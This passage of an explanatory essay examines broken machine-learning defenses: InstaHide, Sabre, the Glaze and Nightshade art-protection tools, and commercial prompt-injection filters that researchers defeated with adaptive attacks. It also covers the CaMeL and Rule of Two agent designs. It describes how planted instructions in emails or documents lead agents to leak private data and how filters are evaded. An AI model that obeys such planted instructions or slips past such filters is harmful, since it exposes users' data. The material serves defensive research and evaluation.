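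| November 18 and 30 | Carlini's team asks what has happened to its submission and gets no answer |
| December 3 | InstaHide wins second place in the Bell Labs Prize; Carlini's team submits the general attack |
| December 4 | The InstaHide authors answer |
| December 5 | Carlini publishes an essay criticizing the award |
| December 6 | Carlini notes that the attack is now on the challenge's website |

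The leaderboard lists the random number attack under its submission date, November 10, so visitors can't see that the attack took almost four weeks to appear. Still, the authors did post the attacks, and the newsletter article *A Privacy Threat Revealed* reported that the authors agreed the challenge had been met.

### A prize for a broken scheme

Nokia, which owns Bell Labs, awards the prize for innovations it considers disruptive. According to TelecomLead's *Nokia reveals winners of 2020 Bell Labs Prize*, Nokia named the finalists in June and gave each a research leader and a mentor from Bell Labs, who helped develop the idea over the following months. A panel then judged the proposals on "a credible proof-of-concept or set of results".

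Carlini's essay complained that the InstaHide team hadn't withdrawn its entry. Two days later, Carlini added an update saying the team had written to him that it told the committee about the attack, and that the committee made the award with full knowledge of it. If so, the team did what one could reasonably ask, and the committee has more to explain.

The committee doesn't seem to have explained its decision in public. Nokia announced all three winners in *Bell Labs Prize winner devises an image-recognition technology powered by light*, where it said that InstaHide lets people share their data "without sacrificing their privacy" and didn't mention the attack. According to Carlini, the Bell Labs researcher who presented the award said he didn't understand how InstaHide was secure, but that "it works nonetheless". The judges may have wanted to reward a promising direction, even if this scheme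 failed. That would be a defensible use of a prize for potential, but then Nokia shouldn't have told the public that the scheme works. The committee may also have found it awkward to drop a finalist after Bell Labs staff had worked with the team for months.

In 2013 Carlini broke kBouncer, a defense that had won $200,000 from Microsoft. kBouncer kept the prize, and Carlini didn't object, partly because Microsoft had awarded it before the attack was published.

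Princeton University announced the InstaHide prize on December 22. Its article, Schultz (2020), *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy*, doesn't mention the published attack either, but the researchers it quotes are more careful than Nokia was. They call the method "light encryption" and acknowledge that it might not withstand every attack. Sanjeev Arora, the team's senior member, calls it "probably a first-cut solution".

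### Was InstaHide ever meant to be secure?

In the November 2020 reply, Arora wrote that InstaHide "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA", the long-established method that protects much internet traffic. He added that the attack was not yet cost-effective in the intended settings. Carlini called this moving the goalposts, because the InstaHide paper had contained no such warning.

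The team's own slides support Carlini on this point. In Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data*, a slide labeled as part of the Bell Labs presentation says that InstaHide "reveals nothing" about the data. A note under the claim says that violating privacy would require solving a hard computational problem, and compares this to the security guarantee in e-commerce. The team may have meant only that both guarantees assume some problem is hard to solve, but a prize judge could easily have taken the note to mean that InstaHide was as safe as online shopping. In a slide added for a 2021 talk, the team claims much less. They concede that the disguise doesn't hide that a picture shows a dog, and hope that it hides most or enough of the rest.

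Zhao Song, another member of the team, defended a more general view in the Princeton article. A secure system, Song said, isn't something that you can either break or not break, and the question is how quickly someone can break it and with what results. Many security engineers would agree. But InstaHide does badly by that standard too. The 2021 slides estimate that attacking a collection of 50,000 images would take over 2,000 hours of processor time. At the rental price implied by Carlini's figures, 2,000 hours would cost about $3,300, or 7 cents per image. That isn't much protection for a medical scan. (The cost per image would rise for very large collections, because the attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of images.)

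The slides list other limits of the attack. It needs the disguised images and their labels, and it can't recover an original from a single disguised image. Another method in the attack paper can do so, and runs much faster on large collections, but the attacker must know the public images used in the blending. The paper also reports that blending in more images, the obvious way to strengthen InstaHide, makes the main attack work better.

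The first limit is the authors' best argument. In federated learning, an eavesdropper sees only the model updates computed from the disguised images, and would have to reconstruct those images before attacking them. Carlini and colleagues didn't show that anyone could do this. But the InstaHide paper had argued that federated learning was safe because the disguise was secure. Someone with all the disguised images can compute everything an eavesdropper sees, so the eavesdropper can't learn more than those images reveal. That reasoning is valid, but the disguised images are now known to reveal nearly everything, so although federated learning with InstaHide might still be safe, nobody has a good reason to think so.

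Carlini's most serious charge is that InstaHide made no claim that anyone could refute, because its authors never defined privacy. An attacker could only propose definitions and show that InstaHide failed to meet them, and the authors could always reply that they had meant something else. Carlini says that for the first four months, before the challenge existed, no one could show with any certainty that InstaHide was insecure.

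The InstaHide paper, at least in the version revised after the attack, conjectures that it is hard to work out which disguised images came from the same original. That is specific enough to test, and the attack's neural network matches such images with 91% accuracy. But the paper gives no figure for how hard the task should be, and the authors could keep the conjecture for cases with more images or fewer copies of each. The revised version describes the attack and its limits in a section near the end, but the abstract still says that an attacker would have to solve "a difficult computational problem".

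(Carlini had no complaint about the quality of the work itself, and praised the first author, then an early-career PhD student, for careful experiments and clear, correct code.)

In *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that the 2020 attack on InstaHide fails if the images are also randomly changed, for example by shifting or rotating them, which is called data augmentation. They then designed a new attack that recovered private images from this modified scheme too, when they could have published it as a repaired defense.

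### Sabre and the gray image

InstaHide's authors could argue about what they had promised, but the second case began with a claim precise enough to be recognized as impossible. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense that filters out some of an image's frequencies and reconstructs the image before classifying it. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its May 2024 meeting. Carlini's offer of a dinner, described earlier, concerned this defense.

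One of the Sabre paper's tests used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Papers commonly let the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3. The Sabre paper also tried larger limits, and one graph showed more than 60% accuracy at 0.5. Carlini pointed out that no classifier can be that accurate at that limit.

If *x* is the brightness of any pixel, then 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1, and so

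|*x* − 0.5| ≤ 0.5.

An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can therefore set every pixel to exactly 0.5 and turn any image into the same plain gray square. The classifier then sees the gray square every time, whether the original was a 3 or an 8. If it always answers "3", it is right for the threes and wrong for everything else, which is 10% accuracy when the ten digits are equally common. Answering at random doesn't help. If the classifier says digit *d* with probability *q_d*, its expected accuracy is

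(*q*₀ + *q*₁ + … + *q*₉) × 1/10 = 1/10,

because the probabilities add up to 1. A stronger attack could only push the figure lower, so 10% is the most that any defense can achieve at this limit.

The argument requires no access to the defense or knowledge of how it works. It shows that the test was faulty, because the attack missed a gray square that defeats every classifier. This makes accuracy figures from the same attack at smaller limits hard to trust as well, though the argument doesn't prove that Sabre is weak when the limit is 0.3.

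Another result should have worried the reviewers. In one of the paper's tables, Sabre was more accurate on images under attack (94%) than on ordinary images (83%). The authors explained that their defense removes noise from its inputs, which can raise accuracy. Carlini replied that, if so, an attacker would do better by leaving the images alone, so the attacks in the test were weaker than no attack.

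A paper at the same conference a year earlier had a similar problem. It reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though a limit of 1 lets an attacker replace any image with any other. Carlini had published the gray-image argument in two earlier papers, so reviewers could have known about it.

### Three rounds of fix and break

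Sabre looked strong because its test code misused the smooth approximations introduced by Athalye and colleagues. The code applied one to a step whose real gradient already worked, so the attack used a poor gradient when a good one was available. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) removed the approximation by editing one line, and accuracy under attack dropped to 0%.

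Carlini told Sabre's authors that their defense was broken. They replied that the code they had released was incomplete, and supplied a new version that also rounds pixel values. The paper hadn't described the rounding. The authors said it wasn't fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini objected that if Sabre is secure only with the rounding, then the rounding is essential and the paper should have described it, and if it isn't essential, adding it can't rescue the defense.

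The rounding didn't help. Rounding leaves no usable gradient, so an attacker needs an approximation, which the test code lacked this time. Carlini added it, again in one line, and accuracy under attack fell below the baseline.

In late March 2024, the authors said that this fix was also incomplete and needed adjusting for color photographs. Over six weeks, Carlini emailed them six times to ask for the code, a description of the change, or the place in the paper that mentioned it, and received none of these. Carlini then contacted the conference's program chairs, who oversee paper selection, but several exchanges with them also produced nothing new. On May 6, two weeks before the conference, Carlini published the attack.

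The third version of the code arrived around May 27, after the conference. It changed some 300 lines, and the paper documents none of the changes. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, and accuracy dropped to 0% again.

This account of the emails is Carlini's, and the authors may remember them differently. Releasing code with a bug isn't wrong, as Carlini also says, and authors who believe in their method will naturally try to fix it. But each fix produced a different defense that no reviewer had seen, while the published paper still presented the original as effective. A critic can never finish this way, because the authors can always say that the attack worked only on an earlier version. One solution is to judge the paper by the defense it describes. By that standard, the first round settled the case, and later versions should have gone through review as new work.

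### Nobody's job to record the result

The proceedings show no obvious sign of any of this. The dblp database of computer science papers lists Diallo and Patras's Sabre paper on pages 2901 to 2919 of the 2024 volume, without a correction or retraction, though dblp could miss a notice on the publisher's own page. A reader who finds the paper on dblp gets no link to the attack, and would have to suspect a problem already to look for the attack.

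Other summaries can repeat the original claims. An AI-written review of Diallo and Patras's conference talk calls Sabre "a genuinely impactful and well-engineered defense" and doesn't mention that Carlini broke it. Such summaries will mislead people who rely on them, even those who never open the paper.

It is hard to say who should have corrected the record. Authors have the most to lose from a correction. The program chairs passed on Carlini's questions, but Carlini's account doesn't suggest that they could make the authors answer or had a procedure if they didn't. Chairs and reviewers are volunteers, and their work is largely over after the conference. A prize committee has even less reason to revisit a decision. This leaves the attacker, who can publish a separate paper, as Carlini and colleagues did with their attack on InstaHide at IEEE S&P in 2021. A conference track for refutations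 would give such papers a regular place. Publishing a refutation is also socially risky, and several people whom Carlini respects advised against publishing the essay on Sabre.

The InstaHide challenge worked better than the rest of the system because it fixed the data in advance and defined how to measure a successful attack. Its leaderboard now shows that the attacks worked. The authors could still dispute what this meant for hospitals, but not that someone had recovered the 100 images. Sabre's authors made a far more precise claim, but there was no fixed version of their code to hold them to.

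Authors who dispute an attack on their defense are sometimes right, so anyone recording broken defenses would have to check the attacks too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* concerns an image defense that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024 and another team then attacked. The rules allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 steps out of 255, but a mistake in the attack's code allowed changes up to 20 times as large, or 160 steps. That is more than half the brightness scale, enough to turn any image gray and so defeat any defense. When the attack kept to the limit, the defense retained some of its robustness.

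## Why do artists still use Glaze and Nightshade?

InstaHide and Sabre had few users outside research, but by mid-2025 people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. A team at the University of Chicago makes both tools and gives them away. The tools alter a picture slightly so that an AI model trained on it learns something false. Researchers have published several ways to undo the alterations, but the team still offers the tools and artists still use them.

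### What the tools do to a picture

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written requests. Anyone who wants it to imitate a particular artist can download some of that artist's work and train the model a little further on it (fine-tuning). According to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), this can take as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The model will then draw any subject in the artist's style.

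Glaze is meant to stop this kind of copying. Image generators don't learn from pixels directly. An encoder first turns each picture *x* into a shorter list of numbers, Φ(*x*), which reflects its content and style. Glaze picks a clearly different style, makes a version *t* of the picture in that style, and searches for a small change δ that minimizes

‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(*t*)‖² + α max(*D*(*x* + δ, *x*) − *p*, 0).

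The first term pulls the picture's numbers toward the other style. In the second, *D* estimates how different the altered picture looks to a person. Any difference beyond the limit *p* adds a penalty, weighted by α. A glazed charcoal portrait still looks like charcoal to a person, but the model may represent it as something closer to a Jackson Pollock. If the model trains on enough of these portraits, it will produce the wrong style when someone requests the artist's.

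Nightshade targets companies that train general models on pictures from the web. It changes what a picture seems to show, so that a model trained on such pictures might, for example, draw cats when asked for dogs. Earlier poisoning methods needed bad data to make up nearly a fifth of the training set, which is impractical when the set contains billions of pictures. But because only a tiny part of the set concerns any one subject, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, needed fewer than 100 pictures to corrupt a model's response to a prompt.

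The team wants Nightshade to make training on unlicensed pictures so costly that companies prefer to pay for licenses, DailyAI reported. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. One artist using Nightshade alone achieves almost nothing, but if many artists use it, companies may become more careful about whose pictures they take, which would also help artists who don't use it. Glaze, by contrast, is supposed to protect the person who uses it.

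Glaze's makers tested it more thoroughly than many developers in earlier sections tested their defenses. They showed artists imitations based on glazed work, and the artists judged the protection successful 93.3% of the time. Without Glaze, 4.6% of imitations failed. The success rate stayed above 85% when the copyist knew how Glaze worked and tried to counter it, such as by adding noise to the pictures or compressing them. A commercial imitation service also failed against Glaze. But Shan and colleagues warned that a future method might defeat Glaze and expose the pictures it had protected.

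### How well Glaze held up

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the protected pictures, first without countermeasures and then with each of four. Three of the four only clean up the pictures before training, with ordinary tools that an unskilled copyist could use. The most successful was a variant of a method that the makers of Glaze had tested and thought too weak.

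To measure the results, the team hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They compared pairs of generated pictures, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five people judged each pair, in separate studies for quality and for style. If a protection had no effect, they would prefer the picture based on protected art about 50% of the time. If it worked perfectly, the figure would be close to 0%. These are the averages over both studies:

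| Tool | No countermeasure | Best single countermeasure | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 26.5% | 40.5% | 53.9% |
| Mist | 14.2% | 43.5% | 57.7% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 16.7% | 44.5% | 54.5% |

Even without a countermeasure, Glaze did worse than its makers had reported. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original results would correspond to at most 10% on the scale they used. Hönig's team fine-tuned the model with a standard public script. The Glaze makers' script produced worse imitations even from unprotected art, perhaps because it used an older version of Stable Diffusion than the one named in the Glaze paper.

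The best single countermeasure raised the rate from 26.5% to 40.5%, where 50% would mean no protection, so it removed about 60% of the effect that Glaze still had. Hönig and colleagues call their best imitations indistinguishable, on average, from those based on unprotected art. That claim depends on the last column, which compares the best of four attempts at each picture with a single attempt from unprotected art. The raters' own votes also seem to have decided which attempt was best, which inflates the figure. If each of the four methods really won 35% of votes, roughly their average against Glaze, and each picture got five independent votes, picking the winner after the vote would give a score of about 57%. A real copyist can also pick the best of several attempts, but would gain less from it than the table suggests. Glaze therefore gives weak protection, rather than none, against someone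 who makes a small effort.

The protection also varied a lot between artists. The best single countermeasure to Glaze had a success rate of 12% on quality and 30% on style for one contemporary artist, compared with 54% and 58% for another. The model imitated the first artist's style badly even from unprotected work. Artists have no way to check which of these cases is closer to their own.

Hönig and colleagues wanted artists as raters, but most they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' limits. Artists might have spotted differences that the hired raters missed, though many people who buy art aren't artists either.

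### Updates and new attacks

Hönig and colleagues told the tools' makers about their results before publishing. They also tried Glaze 2.0, which came out after their user study, and found it no better than the earlier version, though they tested it on only one artist's work, which is in a cartoon style.

In its reply, the Chicago team, which calls itself the Glaze Project, confirmed that the best method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on 2.0, and it released version 2.1 to resist it. It also argued that the clean-up destroys part of the art, especially faces and textured surfaces, and works best on smooth, flat styles. If so, cartoonists were easy targets, although the project had advertised 2.0 as an improvement for that kind of art. The project had first tested the attack using its own version of the code. When Hönig and colleagues shared theirs, the project added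 the new results and acknowledged that their code produced better images. Carlini and the Sabre team never reached that point. But the project supported its claims for 2.1 with sample images, which are much weaker evidence than a user study.

A year later, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) attacked both tools with *LightShed*, a program that learns to recognize and remove their alterations. Because the tools are free, anyone can use them to produce training examples for such a program. The Glaze Project keeps Glaze's code private to make tailored attacks harder, but that doesn't prevent this one. LightShed recognized 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. Foerster and colleagues report that it was also effective against Glaze.

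A detector this good would mostly protect a company from Nightshade. It would miss about 200 in a million poisoned pictures, and 200 pictures spread over many subjects would probably do little damage. If the company threw out the pictures it caught, the artists would still get much of what they wanted, because it wouldn't be training on their work. But LightShed can also restore the pictures, so the company could train on them anyway.

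By 2026 copyists didn't need a special program. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, used ordinary image models with a one-line instruction to remove the protection from pictures. In a user study on Mist, this clearly beat LightShed. They also tried to build protections that took their attack into account, and failed. More capable models removed protections better, so the problem will probably get worse.

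The Glaze Project acknowledges some of this. On its page about Glaze, as of July 2026, it calls the tool "not a permanent solution" and warns that Glaze does little for styles that models already know well, such as Van Gogh's. It lists two known attacks, the one by Hönig and colleagues and an earlier one called IMPRESS, but not LightShed. It also still assures readers that adding noise to a picture doesn't break Glaze. That fairly summarized the project's own tests in 2023, but it is misleading now, because the attack that prompted version 2.1 begins by adding noise. The latest version, 2.2, supports newer graphics cards, but the project announced no stronger protection with it.

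### What the download figures show

Glaze came out in March 2023 and had 740,000 downloads by June. Nightshade had more than 250,000 in its first five days. The LightShed paper puts the total for both at over 8.8 million, citing an article from April 2025, so the figure predates LightShed's announcement that June. Nobody seems to have published a total for 2026.

These figures show that interest kept growing after 2023, but not how artists reacted to either attack. That would require monthly counts from before and after June 2024 and June 2025. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, because an artist who installs every new version may be counted several times, while one who uses WebGlaze, the browser version, may not be counted at all. In October 2025, after LightShed, the Glaze Project (2025) was planning to bring about 500 WebGlaze invitations to a panel, so some demand clearly remained.

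### The case for imperfect protection

The Glaze Project takes Hönig and colleagues to be saying that imperfect protection is worse than none. It replies that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are all useful although none of them is certain to withstand future attacks. (Companies defend commercial filters against prompt injection on similar grounds.)

The user study gives this argument some support. When the copyist used no countermeasure, raters preferred the imitation based on unprotected art almost three times as often as the one based on glazed art. So Glaze does hinder a copyist who downloads some pictures, runs a standard script and does nothing else. How much that helps artists depends on how many copyists are like this, and cleaning up 20 pictures now takes very little effort.

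Protection that lasts only a few years can also be worth having. In the makers' survey of more than 1,100 artists, over 81% said their style had changed during their career, and half of those artists were less worried about theft of their old styles. An artist who is losing commissions to imitations now may reasonably care more about current copyists than future ones.

The alternatives aren't good. Copyright protects particular works but not a style, and lawsuits take years. Opt-out lists only stop companies that choose to respect them. Artists can keep their work offline, but many find customers by posting it. More than 95% of the artists in the survey posted work online. Of those artists, 53% expected to post less or remove work because of AI, or had already done so, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers.

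Many artists were used to imperfect protection before Glaze existed. Over 80% said they had used watermarks or low-resolution copies, which spoil a picture more visibly than Glaze does. This suggests that at least some of them use Glaze knowing it may fail.

### Pictures already online

Glaze differs from a spam filter when its protection fails. The maker of a spam filter can update it overnight, and the spam that got through yesterday does little further harm. A copyist who saved a glazed picture in 2023 still has it and can use any attack that exists today. In this respect, Glaze is more like encryption, where an eavesdropper can store messages until someone finds a way to read them.

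The Glaze Project expects artists to update their tools and glaze their pictures again. Doing so helps against copyists who download the pictures later, but not against those who already have the old version or find it in a web archive. Hönig and colleagues add that older pictures with weak protection make it easier to imitate an artist whose new work has better protection.

Glaze's makers tested something close to this. When artists could glaze only a quarter of their pictures, the protection still succeeded 87.2% of the time. But the copyist in that test trained on all the pictures together. Someone who can tell which pictures are glazed can leave them out, and an established artist usually has more than 20 unglazed ones online. The detector the makers tried found fewer than 53% of glazed pictures. LightShed suggests that better detectors are possible. If so, Glaze would do little for artists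 with a large body of older, unglazed work, even if nobody could remove the glaze.

### Would artists have posted the work anyway?

Hönig and colleagues' other main objection is that a weak tool can leave artists worse off than no tool, because they may post work they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Whether this outweighs the benefits depends on how many users would have held their work back.

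Suppose, with invented numbers, that posting brings an artist $1,000 a year. Ana expects to lose $500 a year to imitators without protection, so she would post with or without Glaze. Ben expects to lose $3,000, so he would keep his work offline without it. Both believe that Glaze prevents 90% of the loss, so both use it and post. If it really prevents only 20%, Ana is $100 better off than without it. Ben earns $1,000 from posting but loses $2,400 to imitators, so he is $1,400 worse off than if he had stayed offline. If the other users are like Ana, the tool then does more harm than good when more than one user in 15 is like Ben. If it prevents 60% of the loss, Ana is $300 better off and Ben is only $200 worse off, so more than three users in five would have to be like Ben for the harm to outweigh the good.

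The survey suggests that artists like Ben aren't rare, since about half of those who posted online expected to post less. It doesn't show how Glaze affected their plans. Glaze's makers asked artists whether they would post a glazed picture instead of the original, and more than 92% were willing. They would have learned more about false confidence by asking whether artists would post a glazed picture they would otherwise keep offline.

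An experiment could answer this better than a survey. The Glaze Project could show a random half of its new users a plain account of the known attacks, including LightShed, and count how much new work each group posts over the next few months. If the informed group posts less, the uninformed group was probably relying on protection it wouldn't have trusted if it had known about the attacks. If both groups post about the same amount, false confidence isn't doing much harm.

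It would also help to know what copyists do. People use public websites to share fine-tuned models that imitate particular artists, so researchers could compare artists who began glazing in 2023 with similar artists who didn't, and count how many models imitating each group appeared afterward. The comparison would be imperfect because artists who fear imitation, or have already suffered it, are more likely to use Glaze.

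For now, artists who would post their work anyway have little to lose by glazing it, apart from some time and image quality. Glaze isn't a good reason for artists who have been keeping their work offline to start posting it.

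## What changed after prompt-injection defenses were broken?

The Glaze Project at least lists two of the known attacks on Glaze on its website. Large companies have been less open about their defenses against prompt injection. The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke in October 2025 included four that developers could buy or download: Microsoft's Spotlighting, Meta's Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor and a detector from the security company Protect AI. All four still exist in some form, and Microsoft, Meta and Google don't mention the attack where they describe their tools. Advice on how to build AI agents has changed more than the filters have.

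### What the makers offer now

| Defense | Date of the maker's page | Offer and claim | Does the maker mention the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | June 2026 | Preview feature, off by default; "enhanced protection" | No |
| Prompt Guard 2 | August 2026 | Free download; detects prompt injections and jailbreaks | No |
| Model Armor | April and October 2026 | Paid service with a free tier; blocks "sophisticated" prompt injection | No |
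| Protect AI detector | December 2024 | Free download; "highly accurate" in English | The page is older than the attack |

Microsoft offers Spotlighting as an optional part of Prompt Shields, its filter for hostile inputs. Nasr and colleagues broke a version that puts special markers around text. Microsoft's product instead encodes outside documents in base64 (a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols) to signal to the model to trust them less. The attack therefore doesn't show how well the product would resist it. In an undated post, Microsoft reported that Spotlighting had cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models from over 50% to below 2%, but the version with markers had also done well in static tests.

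Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* presents a small classifier trained on "a large corpus of known vulnerabilities" and recommends further training on each customer's own data. Meta was franker on the model card for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, which warned that the filter was "not immune to adaptive attacks". The newer page doesn't repeat this warning, though it refers readers to a fuller model card. In September 2026 Meta still had the first version on Hugging Face, with a download counter of about 4.5 million.

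Google makes the boldest claim. In April 2026 Google Cloud's *Model Armor* advertised that the service "proactively identifies and blocks sophisticated prompt injection and jailbreaking techniques", although the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues had succeeded against it 90% of the time. Google may have improved the filter since the attack, but doesn't say so. The technical documentation, *Model Armor overview*, lists some limitations of the design, such as that Model Armor checks each message without the earlier conversation and doesn't decode encoded text. Neither page mentions that researchers got past the filter on ordinary readable text.

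Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* predates the attack by ten months, so it couldn't have mentioned it, but it did acknowledge that the detector might be less useful against "advanced adversarial techniques". Other developers still build on this detector. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026), for example, is a compressed copy made without retraining, so it probably has the same weaknesses.

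### Do the filters at least stop simple attacks?

Nasr and colleagues partly accept the usual reply that filters are worth having because most attackers don't try very hard, but their measurements support it less well for these four defenses than for some others. On agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack failed in only two or three more of about 80 test cases with Spotlighting, Model Armor or Prompt Guard than with no defense. Protect AI's detector halved the attack's success rate. The two defenses that stopped it completely, MELON and PIGuard, aren't among the four.

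This is only one attack on one model, and the filters may do better against cruder attacks, though the crudest often fail without any filter. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried three well-known jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character without rules. The older model Vicuna complied with nearly every request. GPT-4o complied with none of the 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 with at most one, even with five tries per request. A filter that blocks such prompts adds little protection to a model that already refuses them.

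Filters also disrupt ordinary work. Protect AI tested its detector on 20,000 prompts. It caught 99.74% of the injections, 91.59% of the prompts it flagged were injections, and its overall accuracy was 95.25%. These figures imply that about half the prompts were injections and that the detector wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. Real injections are much rarer. If one document in 1,000 contained an injection and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag about 94 of every 1,000 documents, and 93 of those would be harmless. This fits Nasr and colleagues' finding that an agent completed only about half as many tasks with this detector as without it.

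A detector that flags only the clearest cases raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Google Cloud lets customers set the threshold, and advises them to start with high or medium for prompt injection to avoid blocking harmless text.

The best evidence for the reply would be a count of real attacks that a filter stopped and that would otherwise have succeeded against the underlying model. None of the makers gives such a count on these pages. Model Armor has a mode that records suspicious prompts without blocking them, so at least some of Google's customers could collect this evidence. These filters plausibly stop some careless attackers, but without such a count it isn't safe to assume that a particular filter stops most of them.

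### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

All four defenses try to help a model resist planted instructions or catch them before they reach it. A newer group of designs assumes that some attacks will succeed and limits what the model can do afterward. Narisetty and colleagues compare this to the history of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious text. The database would then no longer run that text as a command. Language models have no comparable structure separating instructions from data, because they receive both as one stream of words.

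CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025, builds the separation outside the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a repair estimate to the address in the landlord's last email. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and no outside text. It writes a short program: fetch the landlord's last email, extract an address from it, fetch the estimate, and send the estimate to that address.
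2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second model that has no tools. This model can only return an answer, which the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything computed from a value inherits the value's labels, so the address stays marked as having come from the email.
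5. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against security rules written in advance. One rule might be that a private file can go only to people who already have access to it. If an action would break a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose someone hides an instruction in the email to forward the user's bank statements. The second model may follow it, but it can't fetch a bank statement, and the program contains no step that does. The attacker could still get the second model to return the wrong address, and the program would then try to send the estimate there. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the labels and rules. The idea of using two models came from the programmer Simon Willison, and CaMeL added the interpreter and labels.

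On AgentDojo, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The agent with CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended one, and developers have to rewrite an existing agent to adopt CaMeL.

CaMeL doesn't try to stop attacks that only change what the user reads, such as a planted sentence that makes a summary misleading. Its developers also demonstrated two ways that private information can leak without any forbidden action. For example, if a program visits a website once for every unread message, the site's owner can count the visits and learn how many messages there are, even though the program never sent that number.

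CaMeL, like other designs that fix the plan in advance, has trouble with tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, such as adding any meeting mentioned in an email to the calendar. It can ask the user to approve the action, but people who see many such requests stop reading them. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for such designs.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

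A developer who can't rebuild an agent around an interpreter can still restrict what it combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
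- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an email assistant with all three properties. A spammer sends it a message with hidden instructions (A), the assistant collects private emails (B), and it sends them to the spammer (C). Removing any one property breaks this chain, without anyone having to recognize the malicious message. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without real private data, or need a person's approval before it writes to a stranger.

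An agent can also change its combination during a session. It might start by browsing the web without access to private data. The developer's software would then permanently switch off the agent's ability to communicate before it opens any internal systems, because it may have picked up planted instructions while browsing.

The rule is much easier to apply than CaMeL, but less precise. CaMeL tracks individual values, so an agent can read an untrusted email and still send a file if the rules allow that combination. The Rule of Two treats the whole session as tainted once the agent has read the email. Many of the most useful agents need all three properties, and Meta recommends that these be supervised, usually by a person. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without thinking, that some tasks run unsupervised in the background, and that the rule doesn't prevent less serious harm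 such as false information in an answer.

The rule has spread beyond Meta. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, presents it in guidance for corporate security teams. In its article on the rule, Meta still recommended the filter Prompt Guard as an additional layer.

### Official doubts about a full solution

In December 2025 two prominent organizations told the public that prompt injection may never go away. One was the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which called language models "inherently confusable" and advised designers to concentrate on safeguards that don't depend on a language model and that constrain what the system can do. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* dates the statement to December 8 and reports the agency's view that prompt injection may be worse than SQL injection and harder to counter. The NCSC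 technical director who wrote the statement, named only as David C, said the problem might never be properly mitigated, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*.

Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company also admitted that the agent in its Atlas browser, released only two months earlier, "expands the security threat surface" (Fortune, 2025).

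OpenAI reached a different practical conclusion from the NCSC. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that tries to find weaknesses before criminals do. The rest of the plan, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, is to train models on the attacks found, add safeguards around the models and respond quickly to new techniques. OpenAI hoped this would keep making attacks harder. However, its separate guidance for businesses is close to the NCSC's position, recommending controls on what an agent may do that still work when the agent is "mistaken or misaligned".

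### Did the negative results cause the change?

There is little evidence beyond the timing that Nasr and colleagues changed people's minds. CaMeL came out seven months before their paper. Five of CaMeL's ten authors also helped to break the twelve defenses, so experience with earlier broken defenses may well have influenced both papers.

Meta published its rule three weeks after the attacks but doesn't mention them. It says the rule was inspired by a similar one for the Chromium browser and by Willison's warning about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication. In its design advice, the NCSC cites Debenedetti and colleagues, who proposed a solution, but not the people who broke the filters. OpenAI must have known about the attacks, because two of the paper's authors worked there, but its published argument relies on the comparison with scams.

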